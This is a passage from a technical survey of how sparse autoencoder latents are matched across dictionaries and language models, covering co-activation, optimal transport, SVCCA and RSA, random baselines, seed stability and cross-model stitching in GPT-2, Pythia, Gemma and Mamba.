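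The evaluation used a sample of 100 matched pairs per setting. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b captioned each latent separately, using the tokens that activate it, then judged the two captions "similar" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "different" (1). Because the ratings fluctuated, Cao and colleagues ran the evaluation five times. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of pairs rated similar. The comparison method is Laptev and colleagues' decoder cosine, applied directly between the two layers.

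| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 2.53 (68%) | 2.46 (66%) |
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 1.56 (23%) | 1.49 (20%) |
| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 1.39 (17%) | 1.34 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 | 2.32 (59%) | 1.51 (20%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 25 | 1.83 (34%) | 1.26 (10%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 0 and 25 | 1.83 (35%) | 1.23 (8%) |

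The new method does much better than cosine similarity in Gemma and slightly better in GPT-2. The judging probably favors the new method, though, because both it and the captions rely on activating tokens, while cosine similarity uses only decoder directions. The main results also include no random pairs, so it is unclear how often the judge would call two unrelated latents similar.

Cao and colleagues ran a second check that needs no labels. They replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. The methods scored almost the same. For layers 0 and 25 of Gemma, the loss was 2.74863 for a method with 5% of its pairs rated similar and 2.74866 for theirs, with 35%. Agreement between labels was therefore a poor guide to whether one latent could replace another.

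Labels can also be too vague to separate latents with different functions. Cao and colleagues studied latents in Gemma that fire on the equals sign in sums of two single digits. Running all 100 such sums showed, for example, that a latent fired whenever the first number was 5. A label such as "addition" would fit that latent and many others. Volunteers then ranked candidate matches by these patterns, without knowing which method had produced each one, and preferred the matches from Cao and colleagues' method.

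### From scores to matches

A similarity score applies to one pair of latents, but two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each form more than a billion pairs. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding from the scores which latents match.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with its highest-scoring counterpart. Several latents can have the same best match, so the matching can be many-to-one. The results can also depend on the direction of the search, because latent j's best match may be k while k's best match is another latent.

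One-to-one matching gives each latent at most one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used it to compare SAEs trained on one model from different random starts. They called latents with a close partner "shared" and the rest "orphans". *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes the same procedure with an explicit similarity cutoff and reports the proportion of latents above it. One-to-one matching suits dictionaries of equal size. If one dictionary has 16,000 latents and the other has 65,000, at least 49,000 will have no partner, however similar the models are.

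Feature splitting causes trouble for both rules. Suppose one dictionary has a latent with activations (4, 3, 5, 0, 0), and another has two latents with the same decoder direction and activations (4, 3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0, 0). The two smaller latents sum to the larger one on every token, so the second dictionary has lost nothing. Each accounts for half of the larger latent's summed squared activation (25 out of 50), and its co-activation with the larger latent is 25/(√50 × 5), or about 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.8, neither counts as a match, and the feature appears to exist in only one dictionary.

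Finer splits score even lower. If a latent divides into n parts of equal energy, its co-activation with each part is 1/√n. The largest Sonnet dictionary has eleven San Francisco latents, and an equal split into that many parts would give 0.30. A cutoff low enough to accept such pairs would also accept many unrelated pairs.

#### Optimal transport

Optimal transport lets one latent match several others in different proportions. In Suvorikova and colleagues' version, each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy. A transport plan P says how much of latent j's mass goes to each latent k. The plan has to use up all the mass in the first dictionary and fill all the mass in the second, and the best plan minimizes the total cost

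Σ P(j, k) · c(j, k), where c(j, k) = 2(1 − coactivation(j, k))

They also add a penalty that spreads the mass out slightly, which makes the best plan unique and lets a standard iterative method compute it.

In the splitting example, the transport plan sends half of the larger latent's mass to each of the smaller ones, which shows that the pair together covers the original. The transport cost is still about 0.59 per unit of mass, because each smaller latent has a co-activation of only 0.71 with the larger one. The plan is more informative here than the total cost, because a researcher who looked only at the cost would count the split as a difference between the dictionaries.

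Weighting by energy is important for this result. Earlier forms of optimal transport, such as the one in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), give every unit the same mass. With equal masses, the two halves of a split latent would together have about twice the mass of the original, so some of that mass would have to come from unrelated latents.

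Transport also handles absorption sensibly. Suppose one dictionary has a "starts with S" latent that fires on every such word, while in the other dictionary a separate "short" latent has absorbed 10% of that latent's energy. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealized model, the plan sends 90% of the mass to the general counterpart and 10% to the "short" latent.

The proportions can differ sharply between the two latents. In two of the SAEs trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. So the second latent covers nearly everything the first does, and much more.

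The same calculation works for groups. If I is a set of latents in one dictionary and J a set in the other, the share of I's mass that goes to J measures how well J covers I. If I contains all the deception latents in one model and J all those in another, this share is close to a direct measure of family-level recurrence, however each dictionary divides the concept. The two SAEs can belong to different models if the cost is based on co-activation. Someone still has to decide which latents belong to each family.

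Transport has to allocate all the mass, so it assigns a destination even to a latent with no real counterpart, which one-to-one matching with a cutoff can leave unmatched. Such an allocation will have a high transport cost, so researchers need to check the cost of each allocation as well as its size. In a full dictionary, how one latent's mass is allocated also depends on other latents with the same possible partners, so the proportions in the idealized cases may not hold.

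### Comparing whole spaces

Researchers can also test whether a set of latents has the same arrangement in both models. The latents for "happy" and "sad" might lie close together in each space, with the latent for "Tuesday" far from both, even if the directions in one model are unrelated to those in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs of open models that share a tokenizer. They first paired latents by the correlation of their activations. They then stacked each model's decoder directions into a matrix, giving X and Y, so that row i of X and row i of Y held the directions of the two latents in pair i.

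One of the two methods they used to compare the matrices was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation. It then finds the weighted combinations of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the pairs, finds further combinations in the same way, and averages the correlations. A high score means that a linear transformation relates the two arrangements.

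Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For every two rows i and j, it computes

D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

in the first space and the same distance in the second, then correlates the two lists of distances by rank. Neither measure changes if someone rotates one of the spaces, so neither needs a stitching map. Both lose the link between individual latents, which has to come from the pairing step.

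For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. They computed these scores only on the pairs of latents left after filtering, typically about 20% of them. The filtering removed latents that fired mostly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no shared keyword among their top five tokens, and many-to-one matches. Good individual matches did not guarantee a high score for the whole set, since pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

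### Baselines of random pairs

RSA and SVCCA use different scales, so an RSA score of 0.195 can't be compared with an SVCCA score of 0.70. Lan and colleagues estimated what each score would be by chance by shuffling the pairs and computing it again. The random pairs averaged 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA, so both scores were far above chance.

Chance scores also depend on how many latents are compared, because small groups are easier to line up by accident. Lan and colleagues compared groups of related latents in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B. A group of 21 latents about countries had an SVCCA score of 0.39, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairings. A group of 51 about nature scored 0.30, compared with 0.11 for random pairings. Despite its lower score, only the nature result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

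Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why unrelated spaces often get positive similarity scores. Many whole-space measures start from the covariances between every dimension of one space and every dimension of the other. In a finite sample, covariances between unrelated dimensions are small random numbers rather than exactly zero. The measures square these covariances, so positive and negative values don't cancel. For two unrelated and suitably standardized spaces with d₁ and d₂ dimensions and n samples, the squares add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. Wider models therefore get higher similarity scores unless the sample grows too.

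Choosing the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the score. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, which makes 1,092 pairs, and the highest of 1,092 chance scores will be above the average. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the samples many times and repeating the whole search each time. If m of K shuffles produce a best score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(K + 1).

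Researchers still disagree about how to subtract the baseline. When Gröger and colleagues corrected published comparisons in this way, the tendency of larger models to look more alike largely disappeared for whole-space measures but remained for measures of which samples are near neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to their paper, argues that the correction alone can make the trend disappear. Chance levels differ between layers and models, and subtracting a threshold set by the highest chance level can reverse which of two model pairs scores as more similar. The reply does not apply this objection to the nearest-neighbor measure, whose chance level is the same across layers and models.

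The same reasoning applies to matching latents, because the best of 32,768 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. Ognev and colleagues estimated a floor by matching the raw coordinates of the residual streams, without SAEs, and found a median correlation of 0.14. Separately trained SAEs reached 0.45 between models, well above that floor but well below the 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model, where only retraining lowers the match.

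Some measures have a chance level close to their maximum. Ognev and colleagues computed how many of the four models effectively use each latent in their jointly trained dictionary. A value of 4 means equal use. The result was 3.88, but shuffling latents among others of similar frequency gave 3.65.

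## How far dictionaries trained on one model agree with each other

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ considerably. These differences must come from the SAEs, and the match rate between the two dictionaries gives a baseline for comparisons between models. A 25% match between two models would be close to the best possible result if repeat runs on one model shared only 30% of their latents, but a poor result if they shared 90%.

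### Changing only the seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They then matched the latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents met this test. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

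Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One had a label that scored well and described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, but a researcher comparing two models with one dictionary each could easily conclude from such a mismatch that the second model lacked the citation feature.

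More runs recover some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary wider or let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

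Agreement also depends on the type of SAE, although researchers disagree about which type is more consistent. In GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs, which penalize total activation as Sonnet's do, than between TopK SAEs like GPT-4's. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on Pythia 160M. They tuned each type for consistency, and their TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. They attribute the ReLU SAEs' lower score partly to their having more latents that rarely fire.

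Rare latents were less consistent within the TopK dictionaries as well. Those that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. This is a concern for safety research, because a latent for a specific kind of deception may fire very rarely on ordinary text.

### Changing the width

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They counted a latent in a larger dictionary as unmatched if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of about 0.3.

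Leask and colleagues tested whether the unmatched latents carry new information by inserting them into the smaller SAE, a method they call stitching. Adding all of them reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. Adding latents that did have a close match tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the best similarity cutoff for separating helpful additions from redundant ones was about 0.4 instead of 0.7. A cutoff chosen for one model can therefore miss matches in another.

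Some latents in large dictionaries also combine several simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, and it split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and German. These parts resembled latents in a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. A latent with no single counterpart may therefore correspond to a combination of latents in the other dictionary. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so such combinations account for at most part of the difference between dictionaries.

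Dictionaries of equal width agreed much better in this study, with 94% of latents matched. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier GPT-2 results were this high because the dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

### Whether unstable latents span the same subspace

If a latent does not reappear, the second SAE may have missed the information or divided it differently, just as two people can describe every position on a map using different pairs of axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether something similar to the map example happens in SAEs.

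One study trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the seed. A latent counted as matched in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This matching rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

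Unstable latents had much less influence on the model than stable ones. They fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases or broader concepts, so latents for deception or personas might be more stable than average, although their rarity could make them less stable.

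Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the unstable latents as a group. They found the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one dictionary and measured how much of the variation among another dictionary's unstable latents lay along them. These directions accounted for nearly as much of the variation in other dictionaries as in the one they came from. To show how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered a similar plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

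The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the artificial example. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768 in the residual stream. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large, so overlap there is much less informative than overlap in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

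In their control experiment, SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 had very few stable latents, even though many of their latents received high-scoring labels. Agreement between seeds is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring label that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether matching directions belong to the same latent. In dictionaries for Pythia 70M, matched latents had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had almost none. Stability depended heavily on the number of active latents. The share of latents with a match in both of the other runs was 64% with 64 active, but only 3.4% with 256 active. Many latents never fired with 256 active, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

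Training several dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single one. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbors, with closer latents more likely to reappear. This could help the owner of a closed dictionary estimate which latents are reliable without training another.

### Changing the width and the training text

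Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, with only a few active on any input. They proved that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary of m latents contains every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of m. The proof also requires the right level of sparsity and atoms that do not always occur together.

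To test the theory, researchers trained TopK dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. For the 32,768-latent dictionaries, the share with a match in every larger dictionary was 49% in Gemini and 39% in Nemotron.

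Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different sets of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of training sets. The range was 25% to 57% when a pair of latents counted only if neither had another candidate above the cutoff. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, on the same texts. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and usually about 1% did.

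The PCA result makes it unlikely that the dictionaries matched only because the texts were similar. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, since a small change in the data can rotate components with nearly equal variance. One of the training sets, the full collection, also contained the other four.

These findings are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's, as a repeat run with a new seed shows. In the Gemini embedding model, the match rate fell from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. Wider dictionaries agreed less, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. The percentage can fall while the number of shared features grows if the extra latents are mostly rare ones.

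Gerasimov and colleagues and Peng and colleagues therefore mainly change how the low match rates should be interpreted. Many latents reappear reliably, and some of the others may be different descriptions of the same information. But neither team retested the 131,000-latent Llama dictionary that gave the 30% figure, and Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, not the residual streams for which most open suites were built. Individual latents still depend on the seed, so finding one in a single dictionary is weak evidence that it is a basic unit of the model.

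### Using the same-model rate as a reference level

All the rates in this table use a cosine cutoff of 0.7, but they range from 3% to 94%.

| Study | Model and width | What changed | Matching rule | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B; 131,000 | Seed | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M; 32,768 | Seed | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
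| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2; equal widths | Seed | Nearest decoder direction | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M; 8,192, 64 active | Seed | Match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M; 8,192, 256 active | Seed | Match in both other runs | 3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding; 32,768 | Seed | One-to-one, decoder | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues | Both embedding models; 16,384 | Training text | One-to-one, decoder | 26–59% |

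No single number can therefore serve as the reference level for every comparison. A study of two models needs at least two dictionaries per model, with the same width, sparsity, layer depth and training text as in the cross-model comparison, and should use the same similarity measure throughout. The rates in the table come from comparing decoder directions, so they cannot be the reference for a cross-model study based on co-activation. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures side by side, including the average best similarity and the stricter test that Paulo and Belrose used, which makes it easier to see how much a result depends on the measure.

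One simple way to report the result is as a relative rate:

relative rate = (r_AB − r₀) / (r_same − r₀)

The relative rate is (r_AB − r₀)/(r_same − r₀), where r_AB is the match rate between the models, r_same is the average of the two same-model rates, and r₀ is the rate expected by chance. If r_AB is 24%, r₀ is 2%, and repeat runs on one model match at 30%, the relative rate is 22/28, or about 0.79, so the models agree almost as well as repeat runs do. If repeat runs match at 90%, the relative rate falls to 0.25. A report should give the original rates alongside the ratio, because a high ratio is less informative when the same-model rate is close to chance.

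Repeat runs can also strengthen the evidence that a feature is missing. If a latent appears in nearly every dictionary for one model and in none of several for the other, the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemma Scope 2 already includes some repeat runs, so researchers can measure its reference level of agreement without training new SAEs. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match latents between neighboring layers. Outsiders cannot measure a reference level for Sonnet or GPT-4 because they have no dictionary weights to compare.

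Comparing groups of latents may reduce the effect of the seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than individual latents. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives some evidence from SAEs that group the words in Qwen3.5-2B's vocabulary. For contrasts such as "bug" and "insect", a new dictionary recovered about 75% of the words on which two other runs agreed, compared with 1.4% by chance. However, this test favors a high score because it counts only words that two runs had already found, and the full groups still varied between runs.

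Before concluding that one model has a larger family of deception latents than another, researchers should check how much that family's size and activating examples vary between seeds on a single model. Deception lacks the clear boundaries of the groups that Peng and colleagues tested (word prefixes, places and species), so differences in how people or language models assign latents to the family would add to the variation between seeds.

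## Matching separately trained dictionaries of open models

Researchers can look for counterpart features in two models by pairing latents from their separately trained SAEs, a method called post-hoc matching. Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from the SAEs themselves, since Paulo and Belrose got only 30% agreement after retraining a dictionary on the same model. Most post-hoc matching studies compare small open models, often from the same family.

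### Early comparisons of small models

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers and found a median activation correlation of 0.72. They also checked whether latents that fire together predict the same tokens, using logit weights, which measure how much a latent's decoder direction raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Two latents that fired on "pone", a journal abbreviation in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Although both strongly predicted the full stop that comes next, their weights for the many other tokens were small and noisy, and this noise determined the correlation.

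Bricken and colleagues multiplied each latent's activation by its logit weight for the actual next token. By this measure, latents that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens.

They also looked for counterparts in earlier research. They had previously seen neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-caps text in a different kind of one-layer model, and their dictionaries had latents for all three. They found nothing clearly like the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a model of images and text. Such comparisons cover more varied models but rely on descriptions, which are weaker evidence than correlations.

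Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared two models that differ in architecture as well as seed, the transformer Pythia 160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on The Pile. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model, ran a million tokens of web text through both models, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent.

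| What Pythia 160M was compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with retrained SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia 160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba 130M | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs lowered the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model as well lowered it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. Most of the disagreement between the Pythia and Mamba dictionaries therefore also appears between two sets of dictionaries trained on the same model. The comparison slightly favors Mamba because its 24 layers, compared with Pythia's 12, provide twice as many candidates for each match. Compared directly, without SAEs, the two models' neurons showed almost no similarity.

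More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95, but the closest matches mostly fired on single tokens, such as a prefix or a digit. More complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers the correlation. Most latents that scored below about 0.2 were uninterpretable. A latent for deception or a persona is likely to be complex, so the 0.74 average probably overstates how well it would match.

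Complex latents also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so Wang and colleagues subtracted each latent's score in that comparison from its score with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents, which suggests that the change of architecture had little effect on them. Matches tended to occur at the same relative depth, with layer 6 of Pythia corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba.

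The team then studied how Mamba completes repeated sequences, for example by predicting B after A when "AB" appeared earlier. They replaced selected activations with ones from altered text and observed how the prediction changed. Mamba combines the information about A and B and retrieves it when A returns, much as transformers do, but it stores the information one token later. This is evidence that the models share a mechanism as well as features that fire on the same text.

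### Similar arrangements in related models

Lan and colleagues used SVCCA and RSA, which measure whether matched latents are arranged similarly, to compare Pythia 70M with 160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with 9B, and the chat version of Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared two Gemma chat models with their base models.

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | Latents kept after filtering |
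|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | About 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | Typically about 20% |
| Llama 3 8B chat and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | 7% |

The high score for the base and chat models is unsurprising, because a chat model starts from the base model's weights. Scores also varied greatly by layer. Middle layers scored higher than early and late ones, and the first layer never scored significantly above random pairings. The Llama comparison used a late layer and scored close to the late layers of the smaller models.

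Lan and colleagues paired latents using only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons. A latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens would fire about twice in the 22,500 tokens used for Gemma, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Using 90,000 tokens for the Pythia models gave similar overall scores, but this doesn't show that rare latents were paired correctly.

Lan and colleagues grouped related latents by concept, using keywords that GPT-4 wrote for each concept. They put a latent in a group if one of the group's keywords was among the five tokens that activated it most strongly. The table gives the SVCCA score for each group, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

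| Group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |

All these scores except the one for countries in Gemma were significantly above chance. The emotion group is the closest to the families that matter for safety, but its keywords can select latents for particular words instead of concepts. It had only 24 latents in the Pythia comparison, and "free", which often has nothing to do with emotion, was among the top tokens of four of them in the smaller model and five in the larger one. The score of 0.83 therefore shows that latents for particular words have similar arrangements, but it is weaker evidence about emotion as a concept.

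### What the filters remove

Lan and colleagues compared layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Filters based on top tokens left 4,214 pairs, and removing many-to-one matches left 3,553, or 22% of the dictionary.

The filter removed any latent with even one punctuation mark or space among its top five tokens. Lan and colleagues explain that a latent firing on the "!" in "I am BOB!" may track names, while one firing on the "!" in "that cat ate!" may track food. Correlation could pair the two because both fire on exclamation marks. But the filter also removes latents that fire at the end of a sentence, where a model can gather information about the preceding words. These could include latents for tone or insincerity.

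Filtering can raise the scores considerably. For two SAEs trained on the same small model of children's stories, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing many-to-one matches raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

The 0.70 for Gemma 2 therefore describes a minority of latents, which the team selected partly because their top tokens agreed, and doesn't estimate how much of the dictionary recurs. The random baseline doesn't correct for this selection, because it shuffles the same filtered latents.

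The number of latents that survive also depends on how well the SAEs were trained. On average, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived with SAEs that the team trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20% to 30% with public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

### Stitching one model to another

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took a different approach. Instead of matching two dictionaries, they moved one model's dictionary into another model. They first fitted two affine maps, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If x is the smaller model's activation on a token and y is the larger model's, the maps are

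up(x) = Ux + u

down(y) = Vy + v

Training minimizes the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty for failing to recover a vector after mapping it up and back down, or down and back up. The team fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger model whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with those of the fixed layer.

To measure what the maps lose, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activations to the other model, and used its later layers to predict the next token. The table shows the prediction loss (lower is better).

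| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best result was for GPT-2, where an affine map from the early layers of the small model to the later layers of the medium one predicted text about as well as the small model alone. For Gemma, connecting the smaller model to the larger in the same way gave clearly worse predictions than either model alone, so an affine map loses much of the information the later layers use.

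The same maps can carry an SAE across. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, one maps the activation down, applies the SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these three steps amount to a single new SAE. With E for the original encoder and D for the decoder, its matrices are

E′ = EV

D′ = UD

and the offsets change accordingly. Each latent's decoder direction is simply multiplied by U. The new SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which for Gemma is 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584. It left as much as 42% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B unexplained. It was more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia, starting from a transferred SAE reduced the compute needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%.

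#### Which features transferred

Chen and colleagues compared each latent with its transferred copy, using the measure from Bricken and colleagues that combines activations with logit weights. To divide the latents of GPT-2 small into structural and semantic ones, they had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a latent as structural if it fired on every version, as one for the last comma in a list would, and as semantic otherwise.

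Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings. Latents for personas and deception are presumably semantic, so the average across all latents is a poor guide to how well these would transfer.

A few latents kept their known functions across models. One that switched off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, although it also had an activating effect there that the team couldn't explain.

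Steering gave similarly mixed results. The team made steering vectors that push Gemma to answer in particular European languages and transferred them between the 2B and 9B models. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

These experiments show that some directions from one model can be used in another, which helps anyone who wants to reuse a monitor or a steering vector. They don't show that an SAE trained on the second model would find the same latents. The maps were also fitted only within model families and only on general web text, without the special tokens that mark chat turns.

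*Features of SAEs are universal* reports a simpler version of this experiment on nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. In most layers, one copy's SAE applied directly to another copy reconstructed the activations worse than always predicting their average would. After a fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. However, the post also reports cosine similarities of about 0.9 between the unrotated decoder directions, which is hard to reconcile with the copies differing by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.2.

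### Comparing through the output vocabulary

Models of different widths can also be compared without a fitted map, by looking at which tokens each latent promotes. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used this method on diffusion language models, which refine all positions in a text together over many steps. A model's unembedding matrix W converts an activation vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The method multiplies each decoder direction d by W, keeps the scores for tokens that both vocabularies contain, and scales the result to length 1:

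v = Wd / ‖Wd‖

The similarity of two latents is the dot product of their v vectors. MDLM has 768 dimensions and Dream has 3,584, but they share 42,284 tokens, so their latents can be compared as lists of scores, one for each shared token.

For each of three attributes (sentiment, topic and formality), Zhou and colleagues selected the 50 latents in each model that best distinguished two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. The average similarity between an MDLM latent and its best match in Dream ranged from 0.17 to 0.19 across attributes. Between a Dream latent and its best match in MDLM, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.37. Formality had the highest similarity, perhaps because it depends on words and punctuation common to both models.

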